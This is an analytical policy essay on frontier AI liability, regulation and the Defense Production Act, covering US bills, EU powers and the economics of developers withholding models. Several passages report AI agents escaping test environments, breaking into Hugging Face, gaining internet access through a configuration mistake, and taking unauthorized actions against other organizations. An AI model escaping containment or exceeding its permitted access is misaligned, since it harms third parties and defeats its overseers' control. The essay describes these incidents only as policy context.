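In his February ultimatum, Hegseth directly threatened to use the Act on a frontier model. Officials told Amodei that they could invoke it to use Claude without Anthropic's agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks the legality would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the Act's broad wording somewhat supports that argument. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards would look more like an order for a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something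 it doesn't supply. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if a court saw a developer's training decisions as speech.

Rozenshtein points out that the two threats in the ultimatum were hard to reconcile. The designation treated Claude as a danger to military systems, while using the Act treated it as so essential that the government had to compel access to it. The Pentagon ultimately chose the designation. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected that using the Act against American companies would weaken the country in its competition with China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

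According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), some uses of Title I of the Defense Production Act require the president to find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Such a finding would be the closest thing to an official declaration that the country needs a particular product. It would be easier to make for computing power than for Claude, because the military already had other models.

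### What a company gets for complying

The Act gives some legal protection to a company that obeys an order. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Read literally, this could be a broad liability shield. If the Pentagon ordered a developer to supply a model for choosing targets and the model's mistake killed civilians, the developer could argue that the deaths resulted from its compliance and that the victims' families therefore couldn't sue it.

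The Justice Department argued for a much narrower reading in a brief to the Supreme Court in the 1990s. It said section 707 protects a company only against claims by customers whose orders it delayed or dropped to serve the government first. On that reading, an AI developer would be protected if a bank sued because its service slowed down when the military had priority, but not if the families sued.

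That brief came in a case about Agent Orange, the herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. One manufacturer, Wm. T. Thompson Company, took the work only after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). The government also dictated the formula. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the chemical, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984. Thompson and another manufacturer, Hercules, then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

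The Court held that a defense against lawsuits isn't a promise to pay for them, so it didn't need to decide how far section 707 reaches. A company can therefore make a product under threat of prosecution, follow the government's specifications, and still have to pay for the lawsuits that follow. An AI developer facing an order under the Act would be wise to ask for a written indemnity first.

Most of the Act, including Title I, is due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap spending law that Trump signed in September. Section 707 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, a defense secretary could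 use Title I in a contract dispute only if the president had first declared an emergency, which presidents do fairly often.

### Growing need and public opposition

The government's need for frontier AI as a whole seems to be growing. The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by putting several companies' models into its systems, so it now relies less on any one developer and probably more on the industry. One official told Vincent about refusing to see staff who had not run their work through AI at least once. If all the major developers demanded a liability shield together, as the reactor companies effectively did in 1957, the government could not easily replace them.

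Congress would still have to defend the shield to voters, many of whom distrust AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote was about state regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about a liability shield. But it suggests that members of Congress who say they want to beat China won't necessarily accept whatever the industry asks for in return.

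Public opposition would matter less if voters could see what they would lose without the liability shield. Parents in 1984 could understand a shortage of a vaccine their children needed for school. It is harder to show voters what they would lose if an AI model were less capable or arrived a year later, especially when several companies sell similar models.

Congress could also meet the clearest need, which so far is military, without protecting the whole industry. It could indemnify developers for their military work alone, much as the government did for the Manhattan Project's contractors. The parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could still sue.

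## Is there a regulator strong enough to hold up the other side of a deal?

If Congress decided that it needed frontier AI badly enough to limit lawsuits against its developers, a regulator would have to take over the work that lawsuits do now of finding and stopping unsafe conduct. As of December 2026, no American regulator has clear legal power to do this for frontier AI. The European Commission has much of that power. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the US government some of it, but Congress hasn't passed it.

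### What the nuclear and vaccine regulators could do

A company that wanted to run a reactor in 1957 needed the AEC's permission to build the plant and again to operate it. The AEC could inspect the plant and its records, and could shut it down by suspending or revoking the license.

The FDA had similar powers over vaccines. It licensed both the product and the factory, inspected the factory, and could revoke either license. The 1986 Act also let the government order the recall of any batch that presented an imminent or substantial hazard.

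Licensing is especially useful when nobody knows how dangerous a product is, because the regulator can refuse a license until the company has resolved the doubt. A regulator that can only order a company to stop has to show that the product is dangerous, so the company benefits from any doubt.

The AEC did not always use its powers this way, partly because Congress had also told it to promote nuclear energy. In 1956 its own committee of safety experts reported that they didn't have enough information to be confident that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and at first withheld the report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without harming the public. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974, when it abolished the AEC and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

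### What American law requires of developers now

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small group within the Commerce Department that tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers take part voluntarily. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these are voluntary too, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The center can find problems if a developer gives it access, but it can't make the developer fix them or delay a release.

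The Commerce Department has some power to stop a model. That same month, its export control led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. But an export control is a poor substitute for safety regulation, because it restricts who may use a model and doesn't set a safety standard that other developers could follow.

States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Bloomberg Government, *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor*, 2025). The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but it cannot use SB 53 to keep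 a model off the market. The law mostly makes a developer write down its own safety rules and follow them, so a company with weak rules could comply fairly easily.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It will also create an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

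California has since started to add outside inspection. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a 2026 law, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a target date of January 1, 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. These laws could eventually give California something like the FDA's inspectors, but not the FDA's power to refuse a license.

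### The European Commission

The European Commission already has stronger powers than any American agency. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). At Anthropic's current rate of sales, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, which is large enough to affect its decisions.

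The Commission has barely started to use these powers. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could show how far the powers extend, because some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model that a company sells in Europe but might have little authority over an experiment in California.

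American lawmakers couldn't rely on the Commission in any case. It has no duty to protect people in the United States, and it could change its priorities without asking Congress. A developer could also respond to a European restriction by selling the model only outside Europe. If Congress limited Americans' right to sue, it would need a regulator that answered to Congress.

### The House bills

The Trump administration has mostly tried to reduce AI regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. So the most detailed plans for a regulator have come from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million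 a day. In return, it would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

The preemption drew immediate opposition. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would make existing state laws the upper limit on regulation instead of the minimum. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

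In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt a narrower set of state rules, those on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

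- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its risks when releasing it, and report serious safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows the plan.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a developer would need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to keep checking whether its precautions are good enough.

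Under these thresholds, a company that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but had sold almost nothing would not need a published safety plan, an audit or a verifier, because its revenue would be too low. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the verifiers access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would also require them to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to the public and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass only if the chance of the disaster were below 5%, the point at which the expected harm equals the benefit. Nobody yet has a good way to estimate that chance, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

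A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. If the danger was urgent enough, the Secretary could act before notifying the developer, which could challenge the order afterward. A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 5% of Anthropic's average daily sales in the third quarter, so the fine alone might not be enough to secure compliance. But willful violations would also be crimes.

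This would give Commerce an inspection system and the power to stop a model. It would not be a licensing system, because a developer could release a model without asking for approval. If a verifier thought a developer's precautions were poor but saw no imminent danger, the Secretary could not use an emergency order. The FDA, by contrast, can revoke a factory's license for breaking the rules without showing imminent danger.

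The bill would also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Since July 2025, the department has run a program to promote exports of American AI. An Under Secretary who suspended a leading model would interrupt sales that colleagues there were trying to increase, a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture," using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow (Fortune, 2026). Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals, but the FRONTIER Act's most expensive requirement applies only to companies with billions of dollars in sales. A startup below the first spending threshold would mainly have to publish and report.

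LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in early September, and neither of the two committees responsible for it appears to have voted on it since. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had wanted a committee to take it up in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

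### The Senate talks

Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, have been negotiating a separate bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized the terms Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

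The duty of care would give the government a reason to question developers before an accident. The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would shift some of the burden of proof onto the developer, as licensing does. The value of this power would depend on who decided what was reasonable, and the senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

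By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators do not appear to have published an agreed text since. According to Newsquawk, sources told Punchbowl News that the three had been close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is accurate, Anthropic had considerable influence over the rules it would have to follow.

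OpenAI urged congressional offices on September 9 to pass AI safety legislation, IAPP reported, citing Punchbowl. But Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and he could veto a bill. In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, and the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

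### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals Anthropic had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the thresholds used in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block the model. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

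Outside evaluators would check developers and their models, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, not earn a license. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Weil saw the same problem in letting developers choose and pay their own inspectors.

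Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge deciding whether a model might soon kill 50 people would presumably consider those deaths. The burden on Commerce is a larger problem. Federal judges can act within days in an emergency, but Commerce would have to build its case largely from evidence that the developer holds.

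The draft would also give Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Since it would preempt state frontier laws too, Congress would have to pass a new law each time the rules fell behind the technology. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety plans at least once a year.

After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has grounds for wanting a judge involved. A commerce secretary with the power to suspend models could use it against a company that had angered the president. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection because its orders expire, the Secretary must justify them at a hearing, and developers can appeal. But it leaves more risk with the developer, which could lose weeks of sales to a mistaken order. A 45-day suspension of everything Anthropic sells would cost it about $8 billion in revenue, though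 an order would more likely cover one model.

Hashim also considered the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and the risks of automating AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei said in December that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Anthropic may therefore end up asking for something different from the leaked version.

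None of these laws or proposals would require a license before a developer could sell a model.

| Regulator or proposal | License before sale | Inspection | Power to stop the product | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1957 | Yes, to build and to operate | Yes | Suspend or revoke the license | Replaced by the NRC |
| FDA, 1986 | Yes, for product and factory | Yes | Revoke the license or recall a batch | In force |
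| Commerce testing center | No | Only if the developer agrees | None of its own | Operating |
| California SB 53 | No | No, developers report | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No, developers report | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Commission | No | Yes | Restrict sale in the EU | In force since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | In House committee |
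| Anthropic's draft | No | Registered private evaluators | Only by court order | Anthropic promised revisions |

### Could Congress create the regulator and the shield together?

One objection to any deal is that no agency yet understands frontier AI well enough to regulate it. Nuclear power grew out of a government program, so many of the country's nuclear experts already worked for the AEC or its laboratories. But most people who know how to build a frontier model work for the developers, which can pay far more than a federal agency.

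Supporters of a deal can reply that Congress could create the regulator in the same law that limits lawsuits. Both earlier liability laws also strengthened the regulator. After the dispute over the plant near Detroit, Price-Anderson made the AEC's safety committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on proposed reactors. The 1986 vaccine law added the recall power.

With both nuclear power and vaccines, however, Congress was adding to a regulatory system that already worked to some degree. The Atomic Energy Commission had been able to license private reactors since 1954, and the federal government had licensed vaccine makers since 1902. Even a long-established regulator could fail badly with a new product. In April 1955 federal officials licensed the first polio vaccines within hours of hearing the results of a large trial. Some batches from one maker, Cutter Laboratories, contained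 live virus, and ten people died. The government then expanded its vaccine laboratory and tightened its testing. An AI regulator might also learn from early mistakes, but the first one could do much more harm.

The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers to get around the shortage of government experts. The Under Secretary's staff would need to know enough to judge the verifiers but would not have to examine every model. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report problems, while the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would largely lack one. This incentive works only if someone discovers the failure, though, and a careless verifier could go years without a catastrophe exposing its work. The verifiers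 would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as the developers.

Even on the bill's own schedule, the system would take a while to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans. At the pace AI has been improving, the agency would by then be supervising quite different models from the ones it first studied.

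If Congress granted a liability shield on the day it created the regulator, victims could lose the right to sue a year or more before anyone had properly inspected a model. Congress could avoid this by delaying the shield until the agency had licensed verifiers and they had completed their first assessments. Developers that wanted the shield would then have a reason to help get the agency running quickly. The FRONTIER Act doesn't raise this problem, because it preserves generally applicable laws, which would normally include those that let injured people sue.

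## Can AI developers credibly threaten to leave?

No leading AI developer appears to have told Congress that it will stop supplying its models unless the law limits its liability. Such a threat would work only if the developer would do better by leaving than by facing the lawsuits, and the government would rather grant a liability shield than lose the product.

A developer can leave in several ways, from withholding one product in Europe to closing down. Developers can easily bear only the exits that would do the government little harm. An exit that hurt the government badly would destroy most of the developer's value.

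### Withholding a product from one place

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He was objecting to a draft that might have classed models like GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act treated general-purpose models more leniently than OpenAI had feared, but the company had been lobbying for that since 2022, so the threat may have made little difference. OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU, and it stayed after the European Commission gained the power to fine it in August 2026.

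Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users there until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software code, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. More Italians also started using tools that bypass such blocks. Businesses have since built far more on these models, so losing access would probably hurt more today, but they also have more suppliers to switch to.

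Other products reached Europe late. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Anthropic's Claude app reached the EU about ten months after its release in the United States and Britain. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold from the EU a model that handled images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. These disputes were about privacy and regulation, and none of the companies was asking for protection from damages suits.

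Delays like these are believable because they cost a company little, but that also means they put little pressure on a government. Abandoning a large market for good is much more expensive. If half of Anthropic's sales are American, and California's share of those matches its share of US economic output (about 14%), leaving California would cost Anthropic roughly $4.8 billion a year in revenue. That is nearly 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

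Leaving would also do little to reduce the largest legal risk. If someone in Ohio used Claude to start an epidemic that reached Los Angeles, the victims there could still sue. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California's courts could hear the case whether or not the company sold anything in the state.

### Moving the company

Developers could move their headquarters, and some people warned in 2024 that they would if California passed SB 1047. The bill would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophes, and let the state's attorney general sue those who didn't. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill covered any developer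 doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may have worried about losing them. His other reasons included pressure from members of Congress and an objection that the bill covered models by size instead of use. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. In October 2025, after OpenAI settled the terms of its restructuring with California's attorney general, Altman wrote that he had told the attorney general the company wouldn't threaten to leave the state if sued.

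Wiener's reply applies to most damages suits. A company that sells a product in California can generally be sued there over injuries the product causes there, even if its offices are in Texas. Moving abroad wouldn't change this unless the company also gave up its American customers. A company that moved could also lose many of its researchers, because competitors are often a few streets away and California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

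If a developer moved anyway, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents could keep using the product. A governor might change a bill to prevent that loss. Congress has much less reason to care which state a developer is in.

### Ending frontier development

A developer that stopped selling frontier AI would avoid future lawsuits, but its owners would lose most of the company's value. Based on the earlier figures, Anthropic's owners would do better to keep selling unless the chance of a ruinous judgment was above 83%.

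A threat to cancel the next model is easier to believe than a threat to withdraw one already on sale. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $18 billion, cost $10 billion to train, and cost $5 billion to run for customers. It should train the model only if it expects to lose less than $3 billion to lawsuits. After paying for training, it should sell the model unless it expects to lose more than $13 billion. The reactor companies made their threat in 1957, when they could still avoid most of the spending.

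AI developers have already given up some of that freedom by signing long contracts that commit them to pay for computing power whether or not they use it. If the developer in the example already owes $8 billion of its $10 billion training bill, canceling saves only $2 billion. It should train and sell the model unless it expects legal losses above $11 billion. It could recover part of the money by renting out the unused computers, though probably to a rival.

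Rivals also limit how much a single developer's exit would hurt the government. The Pentagon took a little over six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, partly because of its own security reviews. An ordinary software company could often switch sooner, especially if it already had a backup provider. Rivals might not have enough computing power at first to serve all of the departing developer's customers, but the data centers that developer had been renting would still exist.

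### Pauses over safety

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, which could look like proof that they can afford to leave. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

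OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had restarted before outsiders stopped finding vulnerabilities, which suggests that even a safety pause is expensive enough for a company to keep it short.

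Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety-related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher standard and wasn't a response to any particular incident (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

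Customers kept access to Anthropic's existing models throughout, and OpenAI's pauses covered training, testing and internal use, not the products it had already released. The pauses show that developers can postpone the next model for a few weeks, but they are poor evidence that a developer could stop selling AI.

A company's reason for stopping also matters, because a company that stops over safety can resume once it fixes the problem, while one that stops over liability is waiting for the law to change. OpenAI resumed after adding safeguards, which limits on lawsuits would not have provided. A liability shield might even have made it less willing to pause.

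Fear of lawsuits may still have played some part. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, and any of them might have grounds to sue. But if a company withholds a dangerous model because it fears lawsuits, liability is working as intended, and the government would have little reason to offer a shield to get the model released. In the earlier test, R, the loss from going without the product, can be negative when the product would do more harm than good.

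Amodei has not asked for a liability shield. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argues that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability rules, and that a company should not escape liability just by complying with the new laws. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

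Amodei has publicly supported holding developers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and dividing responsibility according to fault. He might well object to strict liability, but he would find it awkward to tell Congress that Anthropic must leave because of rules he has defended.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer could also keep its best model for its own use and sell weaker ones. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating this, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. Their reasons concerned control of the models, and lawsuits do not come up in the article.

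Keeping a model internal costs a developer less than closing because it can still use the model to do research and build products. Suppose selling the model directly would earn $20 billion, and keeping it internal while selling products made with its help would earn $14 billion. The developer would do better to keep it internal if direct sales would add more than $6 billion in legal losses. That is a lot of money, but far less than the company's whole value.

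A developer that kept its model internal would avoid claims by users and by people those users harmed with it. It could still face other claims, because an internal model can get out. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

If a developer withheld the best model, customers would have to do without it until a competitor released something similar. The government might lose more, particularly an agency that needed a model like Mythos to defend its networks. But a developer could also limit access to selected users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public but let Mozilla and other organizations use it. A developer might offer an agency similar access in return for an indemnity covering that agency's use, and the agency would have a practical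 reason to agree.

### Insolvency and the case of Character.AI

Companies don't usually choose bankruptcy, so a warning that lawsuits will bankrupt one is closer to a forecast than a threat. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, is the clearest AI example so far. It was far smaller than the frontier developers, and by the time it failed it was adapting other companies' open models instead of building its own.

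Several families sued Character.AI, saying their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. One was the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This may be the closest an AI company has come to withdrawing a product because of lawsuits, although regulators were also pressing the company. It settled several of the suits in early 2026.

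Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The high costs would probably have bankrupted it even with a liability shield. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money that year even with no lawsuits and no employees. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

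Character.ai warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, then won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million and planned to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still had to approve both sales, which the company expected to complete around December 31. If they close on schedule, the platform will have changed owners in under three months without going offline.

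The buyer will not take over the accounts of users under 18, the group at the center of the best-known lawsuits. Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block a sale over children's privacy. They counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). So the bankruptcy preserved the service for most users and removed about a tenth of the American accounts.

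People with claims against a bankrupt company can end up much worse off than its users. A bankruptcy court can often let a buyer take the assets free of old claims, which leaves the claimants to share the sale price with other creditors. Character.AI's two sales would raise a little over $52 million, about 5% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company.

A frontier developer would be much harder to sell, but size alone doesn't rule out a quick sale. In 2009 General Motors transferred its main business to a new company about 40 days after filing for bankruptcy, with the US government supplying most of the money. An AI model is a set of files that a new owner could run on the same rented computers. The buyer would also need enough money for computing and would need the engineers, who might leave for rivals during the bankruptcy.

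The sale would be hardest if the model had caused the catastrophe. A new owner could avoid taking on the old claims but would be liable for any further harm, so it might demand protection before buying. The government would then have to decide whether it needed that model. If it did, it could indemnify the buyer for a limited time, much as it protected the swine flu vaccine makers for a single program, without changing the rest of the industry's liability.

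### The best case for a threat

Google can make a more believable threat to leave than OpenAI or Anthropic because it could stop selling frontier models and still have an enormous business. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the engineers who founded Character.AI, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there because managers were worried about safety and the company's reputation. But Google released Bard less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A diversified company may be the first to hold back a risky product, but it may not be able to stay out of the market once a rival that sells little else starts taking its users.

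A small startup with $50 million can't lose more than that, but legal fees alone could use up much of it, and investors might refuse to put in more after the first serious lawsuit. Developers of open models are especially exposed because they often earn little from each user and have little control over how people use a model after downloading it. They could credibly threaten to stop releasing new models.

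But copies of the old models would still circulate, and foreign companies could supply new ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. A government that wanted people to use American open models might offer their developers a liability shield. It could restrict the shield to small companies, so this argument would give it little reason to shield OpenAI or Anthropic.

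Business customers could also put pressure on Congress. If hospitals and banks stopped buying AI that they couldn't insure, developers would lose sales without anyone having to carry out a threat. But a liability shield for developers might make those customers more reluctant to buy. A patient who couldn't sue the developer over a harmful mistake would probably sue the hospital, so the hospital would want the developer to stay liable, or at least to promise to pay the hospital's damages.

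The threat would be most powerful if every leading American developer made it at once, and there are only a few of them. LawAI argues that if American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, Chinese models would catch up and eventually pull ahead, which the US government has repeatedly said it wants to prevent. But Amodei wants to prevent it too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. An executive who believes this has a reason to keep developing AI even when the lawsuits are expensive.

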